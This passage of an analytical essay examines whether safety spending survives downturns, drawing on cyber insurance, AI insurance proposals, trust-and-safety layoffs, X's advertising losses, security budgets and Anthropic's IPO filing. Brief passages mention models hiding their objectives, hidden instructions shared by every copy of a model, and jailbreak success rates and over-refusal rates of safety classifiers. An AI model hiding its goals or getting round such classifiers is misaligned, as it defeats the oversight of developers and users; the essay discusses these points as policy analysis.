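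Insurers argued in court that their ordinary business policies didn't cover data breaches, which left a gap for separate cyber policies to fill. Demand for these policies grew as American states, starting with California in 2002, passed laws requiring companies to tell people when their data was stolen. Many of those people sued, and large companies wanted cover for the legal costs.

Cyber insurance was very profitable. In 2018, the median American cyber insurer had a loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums) of 35%, compared with 62% for property and casualty insurance. The profits attracted competitors, and questionnaires replaced many of the audits. Customers chose the insurers that asked the fewest questions and required the fewest security measures. Woods (2023), in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance*, recalls a practitioner describing the questionnaires as an exercise in "how to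 lie the least". If an underwriter sensed a problem, the broker found another insurer.

Insurers also took on many small customers. In 2020, American companies held 4 million cyber policies and paid $2.75 billion in premiums, an average of about $690 per policy. An insurer that spent 30% of its premiums on preventing losses would have had about $206 per policy, far too little for an audit.

Ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, then made this approach very expensive. AIG's loss ratio rose from 36% in 2018 to 131% in 2021, and the median among the largest American cyber insurers reached 77%. Insurers responded by raising prices. Insurance Insider US's *Marsh US pricing index rises by 14% in Q3* reports a 96% rise in American cyber prices in the third quarter of 2021. Insurers also began to require multi-factor authentication, in which users give a second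 proof of identity besides a password, and endpoint detection, which monitors laptops and servers for signs of an attack.

### The sceptical case

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* that cyber insurers learned to stay solvent without making their customers much safer. Most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so better security often earns no discount.

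This has been attributed largely to shallow assessment. A company can truthfully say on a questionnaire that it uses multi-factor authentication while some of its old accounts remain unprotected. Insurers struggle to check that customers have set up their security measures properly and kept them working. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) adds that brokers and clients press insurers to keep assessments light.

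Insurers could learn from claims which safeguards work, but the lawyers they supply to oversee investigations sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were missing, because people suing the company could use that record. Woods puts the litigation rate at around 1%, so insurers often give up useful evidence to protect against an unlikely lawsuit.

Enforcement is also weak when customers make claims. Woods cites a survey of 5,600 IT professionals in which insurers paid some or all of the costs in 98% of incidents. Woods sees this as evidence that insurers keep their promises, as they must to retain brokers' trust. But paying claims from customers who neglected security adds to the moral hazard that insurance creates. Chubb responded with a clause that increases the customer's share of the loss the longer a known software flaw goes unfixed beyond 45 days.

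Insurance that reimburses ransoms may even encourage crime. Critics say insurers drove up ransoms by being too willing to pay, while insurers reply that paying kept companies in business. One firm that negotiates with ransomware gangs reported that the average payment grew 1,000% in a year. The gangs reinvested the money, which put uninsured companies at greater risk too. Some insurers have since stopped covering ransoms.

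Wolff had already concluded in a book-length history that cyber insurance had not improved security or reduced risk. Much of the evidence for this view comes from the years of easy profits before 2020, so it applies less to the stricter conditions that followed.

### Whether the required controls reduced claims

One cyber insurance start-up reported a 65% drop in ransomware claims between April and September 2020, after it scanned customers' systems over the internet and warned them about weaknesses that gangs were using. The figure is the insurer's own, covers only six months and has no comparison group. Still, the drop is more impressive because other insurers' ransomware claims were surging that year.

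In regulators' data on the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups, the gap in loss ratios between the best and worst quartiles widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020. Trout and colleagues argue that accurate pricing alone cannot explain this, so selecting customers carefully and requiring security controls must have helped.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. If claims had risen by 40% relative to premiums at every insurer, the gap would have grown from 53 points to 74 without any insurer doing better relative to the others. Several insurers had much larger increases, including Chubb, whose loss ratio rose from 28% to 61%.

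The insurance broker Marsh McLennan produced the most detailed evidence on individual controls. Its *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* compares companies' questionnaire answers on 12 kinds of control with American claims and incidents since 2010. The sample was "hundreds of responses", according to Marsh's *Using cybersecurity analytics to prioritize cybersecurity investments*. Companies that automatically applied secure settings to their servers and other systems were nearly six times less likely to have an incident (Marsh McLennan, 2023).

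The broker's second study found much smaller effects for other controls. Companies that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious one, according to Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025). TechIntelPro's *Marsh McLennan Incident Response Cuts Cyber Risk 13%* puts the figure for phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication at 9%.

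Marsh McLennan sells insurance and security advice, so it benefits from finding that controls matter. The companies reported on their own security, and those with good controls may have been more careful in other ways. The studies also measure the effect of controls, not of insurance. Suppose insurers' demands raised the share of customers using strong multi-factor authentication from 50% to 80%, and that it prevents 9% of breaches at the firms that use it. Total breaches would then fall by just under 3%.

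Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. They probably sped up its spread, because a company that needed cover in 2021 had little choice but to adopt it. But ransomware frightened uninsured companies too, and none of these sources compares how quickly insured and uninsured companies adopted multi-factor authentication.

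Loss ratios fell in 2022, but higher prices could explain much of the drop. Doubling premiums would have halved AIG's loss ratio, from 131% to about 65%, even if its customers had suffered just as many attacks. Woods and Wolff add that the war in Ukraine may have disrupted ransomware gangs.

Since 2014, about 20 security companies have offered warranties that pay customers if a product fails to stop certain attacks. These companies can see how customers use their products, and Woods and Wolff found that they impose stricter security requirements than insurers do. The warranties often cover little, however. Rubrik, a backup company, advertised one worth $5 million, but customers storing 500 terabytes or less could claim at most $250,000. An AI developer that guaranteed a model could also monitor how customers used it, and would have the same temptation to write narrow terms.

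### What insurers did when prices fell

Global cyber insurance prices began falling in the third quarter of 2023 and fell in every quarter for at least the next two years, according to S&P Global (2025). In the first quarter of 2026, American prices were close to flat, but British prices fell by 7% on average and by 19% for companies with revenue of £1 billion to £5 billion. A broker at Marsh told Dyson (2026) that the British market was "a bit of a bloodbath". Prices were still above their pre-2019 levels.

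Insurers clearly relaxed the terms of their cover, which one told Dyson was "broader than ever". It is much less clear whether they also relaxed their security requirements. Risk & Insurance's *The Cyber Insurance Conundrum*, a trade-press opinion piece, warns that construction firms may now get policies with minimal controls against payment fraud, but does not report how many have. An underwriter at Axa XL said the company still turned down risks when the price was too low, but that is little evidence of how much security it requires.

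Insurers probably kept the requirements that were cheap to meet and relaxed some of the expensive ones. Most customers already have multi-factor authentication, so requiring it loses few sales. Scanning a customer's systems from the internet costs the customer almost nothing. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), Trout reports that insurers now scan continuously and agree on requiring multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection. If AI insurance follows the same pattern, insurers in a price war would find it easier to keep automated checks than to keep the quarterly test attacks that AIUC-1 requires.

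AI insurers may also face stronger pressure to be lenient. Dyson reports that cyber insurers compete especially hard for first-time buyers, and almost everyone who buys AI insurance is a first-time buyer. A common minimum standard would make it harder for insurers to win customers by requiring less of them. *Insurance and Ransomware* (Schneier, 2021) quotes a British report that recommended developing such a standard for cyber underwriting.

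Insurance prices depend more on insurers' capital and claims than on customers' sales, so they would not necessarily fall in an AI downturn. Insurers would probably loosen their conditions if they had plenty of capital and few AI companies were buying cover. After a series of expensive AI failures, the insurers that stayed in the market would probably tighten them.

### When insurance reduces harm

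*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out a theory of when insurance reduces harm more than lawsuits, customers and self-interest would alone. Trout works for AIUC but says AIUC did not fund the research.

The effect of insurance on safety depends on how far companies' precautions fall short without it and whether insurers would correct this. A company may take too little care because it could not pay for a disaster larger than its assets, because it expects a government bailout, or because rivals would copy its safety research. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections, conditions and prices more than offset moral hazard, the tendency of insured companies to take less care.

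Trout expects insurance to help most with rare catastrophes that hurt people other than customers. Customers already punish companies for many ordinary product failures. The table applies Trout's four factors to both markets.

| Factor | Insurers do most when | Cyber insurance | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policyholder | It is a large company | Millions of policies, many for small firms | A few large developers |
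| Risk | Losses are rare and huge, and the policy covers them | Frequent attacks by criminals who adapt; many policies exclude catastrophes | Possible catastrophes, fast-changing technology, some criminal misuse |
| Insurer | It specialises, or its policyholders own it | Mostly general insurers | A suitable specialist would have to be created |
| Market | One or a few insurers dominate | Many insurers compete on price | Little cover for catastrophes |

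Some of cyber insurance's problems carry over to AI. Companies can hide many AI failures, as they hid cyberattacks, and few insurers employ people who can inspect a complex system. But many AI failures are accidents rather than attacks by an adversary who adapts, which could make them easier to predict. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt this will help much, because AI changes too quickly for past losses to be a good guide to future ones. They add that AI risks fall under many types of policy, so insurers have less chance to build expertise. In reply, Trout points out that insurers can get new data cheaply by attacking an AI system themselves.

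### One model failing everywhere

The biggest difference may be how many customers a single failure can affect. Cyber insurers already worry that a flaw in Windows or an outage at Amazon's cloud service could affect much of their business at once. They have coped with large failures so far. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, but the American industry's loss ratio that year was only 32%. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted computers around the world and cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, but insurance prices did not rise much.

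Limits and exclusions helped, since insurers covered only part of the damage. Cloud companies also spread their work across many data centres, and by early 2024 no outage had hit all of one provider's centres at once. Spreading copies of an AI model across data centres offers less protection because the copies are identical. If training leaves the model vulnerable to a hidden instruction, every copy in every data centre has the same weakness.

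Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 vendors that use the same model, and each has a 1% chance a year of a $5 million loss. Expected losses are $50 million a year, and the insurer collects $100 million a year in premiums, enough to pay 20 claims. If the failures are independent, about ten vendors will claim in a typical year, and more than 20 will almost never claim. If one flaw causes all the failures, each year the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $5 billion, which is 50 years of premiums.

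Real losses would fall between these extremes. A vendor that limits refunds to $50 would lose less than one with no limit, and a developer that found the flaw quickly could fix it for everyone. But an insurer cannot protect itself by signing up more vendors if they all use the same model. It has to limit its cover, exclude failures of the model, or get the developer to make the model safer, and the first two are much easier.

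### A mandate or a mutual

Trout concludes that insurance could make frontier developers much more careful, but probably won't without government action. Insurers would refuse to cover catastrophes or would charge premiums of more than 10% of the maximum payout, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber policies. The largest developers would cover their own losses instead of buying insurance.

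Trout's proposed mandate would apply only to the few developers at the frontier and only to specified catastrophic risks, such as an AI system causing critical infrastructure to fail. Each developer would need about $2 billion or more of cover from an insurer with a strong financial rating, and could not insure itself through a captive. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few hundred million dollars of cover would cost 6% to 10% of the limit. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, or 1.2% to 2% of revenue for a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion.

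Trout doubts that ordinary insurers would offer much more than $500 million in coverage, so the industry would need a new institution. Trout prefers a mutual, which could share safety research and borrow engineers from its members. If the industry failed to create one, the government could make insurers form a pool to cover its companies.

Both are modelled on nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers, an insurance pool, employs its own nuclear engineers and regularly inspects plants. By the 1970s, insurers put the chance of a serious accident at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor ran, which proved far more accurate than the government's estimate of 1 in 20,000. But the pool already covered plant operators at the time of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and the industry created its mutual insurer only afterwards. Federal regulators could also revoke a plant's licence. The nuclear record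 therefore supports using insurance alongside strong regulation more than relying on insurance alone.

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could tell a safer AI developer from a riskier one. Trout answers that even crude premiums would rise with the scale of a developer's business, which would discourage reckless expansion. That could reduce harm, but a developer would get no discount for hiring more safeguard staff.

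A mandate would also make insurance a legal requirement rather than something customers demand, so developers would have to keep paying for it in a downturn for as long as they ran frontier models. But developers would own a mutual themselves, and when short of money they could vote for fewer inspections. The requirement for a strong financial rating would make it harder for the mutual to underprice the risk, but would not guarantee that it kept its inspectors.

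## What was cut and what was kept in earlier budget squeezes

Frontier developers have not been through an AI downturn, but technology companies have cut safety staff before. In 2022 and 2023, several large companies shrank their trust and safety teams, which write and enforce a platform's rules against abuse, or their responsible-AI teams, which look for bias and other harms in AI products. Corporate cybersecurity budgets came under pressure from 2023 to 2025, but on average they still grew, at a slower rate than before. None of these functions sells anything directly, so comparing them gives some idea of which AI safeguards would survive a downturn.

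### Trust and safety teams in 2022 and 2023

| Company | Company-wide cuts | Cuts to safety or responsible-AI staff | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | About half its staff in November 2022 | About 15% of trust and safety in that round, and almost all of a team that studied harms from its algorithms | Most front-line moderators |
| Meta | 11,000 jobs (13%) in November 2022, then 10,000 more | A "responsible innovation" team of about two dozen | A separate responsible-AI team, until late 2023 |
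| Google | 12,000 jobs (6%) in January 2023 | About a third of Jigsaw, a unit that builds tools against online abuse | Its main trust and safety teams |
| Microsoft | 10,000 jobs (just under 5%) in early 2023 | The last seven members of an ethics team that once had about 30 | Its Office of Responsible AI, which sets policy |
| Twitch | Just over 400 jobs in March 2023 | Its ethical AI team | Product teams, which took over the work |

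The company-wide figures come from the companies, and most of the team figures come from press reports based on staff accounts. The 15% figure for Twitter comes from Yoel Roth, then its head of trust and safety, who resigned within a week of the layoffs.

The companies mostly kept the people who handled daily complaints and wrote policy. They closed small teams that examined products and advised the engineers who built them. Microsoft's ethics team, for example, had helped designers apply the principles that the Office of Responsible AI wrote. After the team closed, Microsoft still had the principles but fewer people to check whether a product followed them.

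The cuts had to do with speed as well as lack of money. In a late 2022 recording obtained by the newsletter Platformer, a Microsoft executive told the ethics team that senior leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly.

Meta's later decisions had even less to do with money. It split up its responsible-AI team in late 2023 and moved most of the members to generative AI. In January 2025, while its revenue was at a record high, it ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. A developer's safety work can therefore shrink even when its business is booming.

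### X as a test of customer pressure

Advertisers had unusual power over Twitter. They supplied about 90% of its revenue, did not want their advertisements next to hateful or illegal posts, and could leave quickly. SpaceX, which has owned the platform since early 2026, describes its advertising contracts as "typically cancellable short-term arrangements". A bank that has built a chatbot on one model would need much longer to switch.

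Elon Musk bought Twitter, later renamed X, in October 2022, and the company kept cutting after the first layoffs. *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, gives X's own figures. Trust and safety staff fell by a third worldwide, directly employed moderators by more than half, and safety engineers by 80%.

Musk said in April 2023 that the company had shrunk from just under 8,000 people to about 1,500, a cut of roughly 80%. Trust and safety therefore lost a smaller share of its staff than the company did, although the trust and safety total probably includes moderators employed by outside contractors. Safety engineers, who build the tools that find abuse, were cut at least as deeply as the company overall. X lost most of the people who could improve its detection of harmful posts, while keeping many of those who handle such posts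 one at a time.

Many advertisers left Twitter, now called X. Its advertising revenue fell 66%, from $1.08 billion in the second quarter of 2022 to $367 million in the second quarter of 2026 (Kirkland, 2026, *SpaceX Earnings Reveal X's Incredible Shrinking Ad Biz*). In the filing for its share sale, SpaceX attributed a $595 million drop in 2024 to "the loss of advertising partners".

Advertising revenue partly recovered in 2025, rising by $116 million, according to the filing as quoted in Techdirt's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Shows Elon’s Twitter ‘Business Genius’ Was A Fantasy* (2026). That was about a fifth of what X had lost the year before. In the first half of 2026, revenue was $183 million lower than a year earlier, which more than offset the gain. SpaceX blames the first quarter's fall on a rebuild of its advertising software. Revenue rose slightly in the second quarter, but the first quarter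 is normally the weakest of the year.

X also tried to restore some of what it had cut, announcing plans in early 2024 to hire 100 moderators in Austin, Texas. Kirkland writes that X has spent the past year trying to regain its reputation with advertisers, without winning back their spending. If lost customers are this slow to return, managers should be more reluctant to cut safeguards than a single year's accounts would suggest.

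The safety cuts cannot explain all the lost revenue. General Motors paused its advertising the day after Musk took over, a week before the layoffs. AdNews' *Elon Musk and advertisers make up* (2026) says advertisers withdrew over brand safety when Musk promised to ease restrictions on content. In late 2023, Musk swore at departing advertisers from the stage of a New York Times event. These customers were reacting to what Musk said and did in public, and few could have known how many safety engineers X still had.

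### Whether X had a floor

Under the simple model, a company should keep a safeguard if the profit at risk exceeds the safeguard's cost. The filing allows a rough comparison for 2024. That year SpaceX's AI segment, then mostly X, saved $148 million on staff, offices and professional fees in its overheads, which include some content moderation. Safety staff can account for only part of that saving. At the 50% margin used in the earlier examples, losing $595 million of advertising revenue reduces profit by about $298 million, twice the full $148 million.

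This comparison is a little unfair to Musk, because the largest layoffs came in 2022 and 2023 and their savings don't appear in the 2024 figure. The same segment made $1.2 billion in 2023 before interest, depreciation, restructuring and a write-down of the Twitter brand. Cutting nearly everything at once kept the business going even though advertisers left, but an owner who cuts on that scale may never work out what each team was worth.

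The X case therefore supports half of the claim about a commercial floor. Customers imposed a large cost on a company that neglected their demands, but the cost did not stop the owner, so it set no minimum for safety spending. Customer pressure works only if managers respond to lost sales. Musk had taken Twitter private, so no outside shareholders could remove him for losing sales.

Advertisers have even less leverage over X now. Its advertising made up about 5% of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with about 90% of Twitter's before the takeover. In the third quarter, SpaceX's AI revenue reached $7.6 billion, helped by leasing out computing power (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). A frontier developer inside a company with other large businesses, such as Google, could similarly withstand a loss of AI customers for longer than one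 that depends on selling its models.

Meta's experience in 2025 also suggests that customers mainly punish suppliers they can replace. Its advertising revenue kept growing after it loosened its rules, and few companies could do without Facebook and Instagram, whereas many could do without X. An AI developer whose model is clearly the best would be in Meta's position, and one with several close rivals would be in a position more like X's.

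### The lawsuit over a shared safety standard

Customers have more power when they act together. In 2019, the World Federation of Advertisers set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) to develop common standards for keeping ads away from harmful content. X sued the federation and several large advertisers in August 2024, alleging that they had used GARM to organise an illegal boycott. The federation closed GARM within days.

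A federal judge dismissed X's lawsuit over GARM in March 2026 because X had not shown that it suffered harm under antitrust law, according to Claims Journal's *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute* (2026). But the World Federation of Advertisers settled in July and promised not to revive GARM or create anything similar. X is still trying to reinstate its claims against ten advertisers, with the US Justice Department's support, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026).

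The complaint about GARM had some basis. AdNews notes that the House Judiciary Committee found evidence of organised boycotts of platforms and news organisations that the group disfavoured. Large buyers can misuse a shared standard to punish a supplier for its politics.

Still, the outcome should worry anyone who hopes AI buyers will act together. If banks pooled their audits of a developer, the developer might sue, and the banks might give up the arrangement to avoid the legal bills, even if they had a good chance of winning. Buyers would probably run less risk if they shared test results and each decided separately what to buy.

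### Security budgets under pressure

Companies were less inclined to cut cybersecurity. In 2009, during the last deep recession, PwC surveyed more than 7,000 executives, and just over 60% expected their security spending to hold steady or rise the following year. Some of those budgets may have fallen anyway.

The pandemic gave a clearer result. In spring 2020, Gartner forecast that spending on IT would fall 8% that year while spending on security would grow 2.4%. It later put the growth in security spending at 6.4%. But companies had just sent millions of employees to work from home, which created new security problems, so 2020 was not a typical recession.

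The best recent series on security budgets comes from IANS, which advises security teams, and Artico Search, which recruits for them. They survey chief information security officers, the executives in charge of protecting a company's systems. The following figures are from their *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025).

| Year | Average budget growth | Budgets that stayed flat | Budgets that fell | Average growth in team size |
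|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 16% | 26% | 9% | 25% |
| 2022 | 17% | 18% | 4% | 31% |
| 2023 | 6% | 28% | 9% | 16% |
| 2024 | 8% | 26% | 12% | 12% |
| 2025 | 4% | 39% | 14% | 7% |

The survey had 550 respondents in 2023, more than 750 in 2024 and 587 in 2025. The average budget never fell, and even in 2025 only about one company in seven cut its budget. But inflation was near 3%, so 4% growth in the average budget was only about 1% in real terms, and the 39% of companies with flat budgets could buy less than before.

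Different companies answer the survey each year, which makes some comparisons unreliable. IANS and Artico Search report that security spending rose from 0.48% of revenue in 2022 to 0.63% in 2023. If budgets grew 6%, revenue at the same companies would have had to fall 19% to produce that change, so the mix of respondents must have changed a good deal. Respondents also have an interest in reporting tight budgets, since the report encourages them to use its findings when they ask for more money.

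Growth stayed weak in 2026. Muncaster's *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (2026) reports that the new edition of the survey, with more than 500 respondents, found overall funding flat. ISG's *2026 Cybersecurity Study* (2026) found average growth of 5%.

The American economy grew throughout these years, and companies held back spending because they were uncertain about tariffs, inflation and interest rates. We therefore can't use the series to estimate how much companies would cut security spending if their own sales halved.

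### What changed inside the security budget

A company can protect its security budget and still get less security from it. Steve Martano, a recruiter at Artico Search, says in the 2025 report that security chiefs often get money for tools but not for the staff needed to use them fully. Only 45% of security teams grew that year, down from 67% in 2022, and 11% of security chiefs said they had enough staff. Security chiefs reported that shortages had delayed or cancelled security projects and increased the risk of breaking rules.

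Average team size still grew 7% in 2025, faster than budgets. A company that matched both averages would have had about 3% less to spend per person. Small teams distort the headcount figure, though, because a team that goes from two people to three has grown 50%.

Outsourcing also rose, from 9% of security budgets in 2021 to 12% in 2025. IANS Research (2025) describes a trend towards fewer tools and vendors, and towards hiring outside firms to run security. Some of this is sensible, since a company may own three products that do the same job. But an outside firm that monitors fifty clients will know each one less well than an employee would.

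Security chiefs' pay rose 6.7% in 2025, while their departments' budgets grew 4%, according to ASIS's *More Money for More Problems*.

The evidence of erosion is mixed. Staff accounted for 38% of the average security budget in 2021 and 39% in 2025, so companies did not replace people with software on a large scale. The survey measures money and headcount, not how often companies tested their defences or how many weaknesses they left open. The accounts of delayed projects are plausible, but they are not enough to tell how much protection companies lost.

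A safeguard budget can also shrink relative to workload. Suppose an AI developer's safeguard budget grows 4% a year while the number of products and agents its staff must check grows 30% a year. After two years the budget is 8% larger but the developer is spending 36% less on each thing it checks, even though its accounts would show that it had protected safety spending throughout.

### Why security did better

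Companies had several reasons to keep paying for security. Business buyers send security questionnaires before they sign contracts. Laws require companies to protect personal data and report breaches, and some insurers require particular controls. Criminals also keep attacking whatever the state of the economy.

Differences between industries help a little to separate these causes. IANS and Artico Search found that budgets grew more than 5% in financial services, insurance and technology in 2025, and least in health care, retail, hospitality and professional services. American hospitals must by law protect patients' records, and are often attacked by criminals. If law or attacks were enough to protect a budget, health care should not be near the bottom. The money available seems a better explanation, since IANS and Artico Search describe insurers as enjoying record profits. The small hospital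 that could not afford its audits also fits this explanation.

Attacks do not fully explain the timing either. Criminals did not become much less active between 2022 and 2023, yet budget growth fell from 17% to 6%. Fear of attacks probably keeps companies from cutting below a minimum, while profits and interest rates determine how much more they spend.

Customers' effect on security budgets is harder to isolate. Technology companies face many security questionnaires from buyers, and their security budgets grew faster than most, but many of these companies also benefited from the AI boom. A proper test would compare similar companies in the same industry, with the same legal duties and similar exposure to attacks, where only some had customers who asked about security. The IANS and Artico survey does not make that comparison, so it can't show that customers protected the budgets.

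Direct spending on compliance is small. Software for governance, risk and compliance makes up 7% to 11% of security software budgets, depending on the company's size, or 2% to 3% of the whole security budget. The law influences more spending than these figures include, because companies also use general tools such as monitoring to meet legal duties.

Twitter shows that the law can add protection when an owner ignores customers. Advertisers could only leave after the damage was done, but a Federal Trade Commission order gave employees a reason to refuse an instruction beforehand. The commission, the American consumer protection agency, had required the company to maintain a security programme since 2011, and in May 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million for breaking that order. The order did not make the security function safe, and Twitter's heads of security, privacy and compliance all resigned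 within about two weeks of Musk's takeover. But the commission's chair wrote in 2024 that Musk had wanted to give outside writers a level of access to internal systems that would probably have broken the order, and that security employees had limited it.

### AI assurance in a downturn

If companies treat AI assurance as they have treated security, in a bad year they will usually slow its growth, leave posts empty, postpone tests and ask suppliers for discounts rather than abolish it. A bank would keep its inventory of AI agents and its yearly questionnaire, but might retest the refund agent every two years instead of every year. The developer would lose few contracts, but customers would ask it fewer hard questions.

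New kinds of assurance also have to compete for money that companies have not already committed. *AI tops cybersecurity spending as CISOs boost budgets* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 69% of security chiefs in the 2026 survey made AI for security their main priority for new spending. This category covers tools that use AI to defend a company, not tests of the company's own AI. In ISG's study, 58% of respondents said their security budgets were too small to deal with AI-related risks.

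The comparison with security may still be too optimistic, because a company that neglects security usually harms itself. When criminals lock its files, its business stops and its managers know within hours. The bank would also quickly notice and suffer if its refund agent failed, but most misuse of a frontier developer's models harms strangers.

Misuse filtering is therefore closer to trust and safety than to security. Its funding depends on customers' dislike of scandal, the law and what company leaders believe. The companies in the table above were quickest to close the small teams that, like long-horizon alignment researchers, looked for problems nobody had yet complained about.

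## Where safety money comes from inside frontier AI companies

Banks, hospitals and insurers pay frontier developers almost nothing for assurance itself. Developers fund their safety work from general revenue and investors' money, and their managers decide how much to spend on it. Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its public share sale, amended in November, shows in unusual detail how one of these companies earns and spends money.

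### What Anthropic earns and owes

Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, put the share at 80% in June, before the filing. The filing instead groups customers by how much they spend. According to Sacra, a research firm, more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September and together supplied 74% of revenue. Few of those customers can be individuals, and some of the roughly 40 million smaller customers are also businesses, so the two figures are consistent.

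The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of roughly $1.7 billion each. A customer that size could get the company to consider almost any safeguard it wanted, or the removal of one it disliked. The bank's refund agent, at $720,000 a year, would put the bank among the 11,900 customers but not among the roughly 1,900 that spend more than $1 million.

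*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose to $17.0 billion in the third quarter, from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier. But the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic attributed this mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than long-term contracts, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

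Computing, Anthropic's largest cost, took $8.9 billion in the first half of the year, or 55% of revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, attributes $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion net loss for the same period to non-cash accounting charges. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so it was not short of money for safety work.

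A downturn could change that quickly. The November amendment put Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. Rijo describes this as spending over the next two decades, which averages about $45 billion a year. At the third quarter's pace, annual revenue would be $68 billion. If revenue halved to $34 billion, it would not cover the average computing bill, let alone salaries.

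The business customers who press Anthropic for security might also be the first to leave. Matt Rogers, who runs the technology company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

Anthropic presents safety to investors partly as a cost. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) summarises the company's warning that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue growth. Unsafe AI would also be expensive. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

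Companies list every risk they can think of in these filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence of how large Anthropic expects the costs to be. In its marketing, Anthropic instead emphasizes the benefits to business customers. It describes research on how models work, in an information sheet on safety and security, as a way to keep AI "a reliable and beneficial tool for enterprises."

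### No company reports a separate safety budget

No frontier developer appears to publish a separate figure for safety spending. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $49.3 billion of research and development spending in 2024, but that covers everything from search to self-driving cars. In July 2023, OpenAI publicly promised a new alignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI never provided the promised amount.

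A published budget would also be easy to inflate, because so much of the work improves both safety and the product. If an investor compared two developers' safety budgets, the difference might mostly reflect how broadly each defined safety work.

Outsiders can roughly estimate safety spending from staff numbers. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to alignment and security work during 2026 and was moving more than 100 others. If the total is 150 people, and assuming each costs $1 million a year, the company is redirecting $150 million a year, or about 0.2% of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Total safety spending must be higher, because this estimate leaves out everyone who already worked on safety and the computing they use. But the transfer, the largest shift towards safety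 that Anthropic has described, costs about 3% of what the company spent on short-notice computing in one quarter.

### Who would miss each kind of safety work

Without a budget to examine, it helps to ask who would notice if a developer stopped each kind of work.

| Safety work | Who would notice | When |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Nearly every customer | Within days |
| Resistance to malicious instructions hidden in documents | Customers whose AI agents read outside material | After the first successful attack |
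| Logging | Auditors and investigators | When they need to explain an incident |
| Misuse filters | Victims, police, journalists and governments | After serious harm |
| Interpretability | Researchers, and safety staff who use the results | Perhaps years later |
| Research on future systems | Almost nobody outside the company | Perhaps only once a dangerous model exists |

Customers such as the bank lose money when a model is unreliable or follows hidden instructions, so a developer that cut work on either problem would soon lose sales.

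Customers push for some logging safeguards and against others. A bank wants a full record of what its own agent did, but it may not want the developer to keep a copy, even though the developer could search that copy for signs of misuse. Mowshowitz lists "data retention issues" with Anthropic's Fable model among the reasons for the company's weaker third quarter.

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's outputs from its internal calculations. It could reveal that a model was hiding its objectives. It might also one day help a bank explain a loan decision, but few buyers can require such explanations now, because no developer could provide them.

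### Misuse filters and complaints about refusals

The prices cloud providers charge for filters don't show how much a developer spends on its own filters. Anthropic has published figures for one kind, constitutional classifiers, which are smaller models that check conversations for help with making dangerous weapons. Anthropic writes rules for what is and isn't allowed, uses a language model to generate many examples of each, and trains the classifiers on those examples.

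An early prototype of the classifiers refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a more practical version, which cut the success rate of attempts to get round Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, January 2026) describes a cheaper successor, in which a simple check screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier.

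| Version | Extra computing | Refusals of real traffic | Refusals per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 23.7% | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filter | 3,800 |
| January 2026 | About 1% | 0.05% | 500 |

Nearly all real traffic is harmless, so these refusal rates are a fair approximation of how often the filter wrongly blocks someone.

The fall in cost makes a filter much more likely to survive a downturn. Suppose Anthropic spent half of its first-half computing bill, or about $4.5 billion, on answering customers, and the filter checked all of that work. The 2025 version would have cost about $1.1 billion over those six months and the 2026 version about $45 million. A finance chief looking for savings would certainly notice $1.1 billion but could leave $45 million alone.

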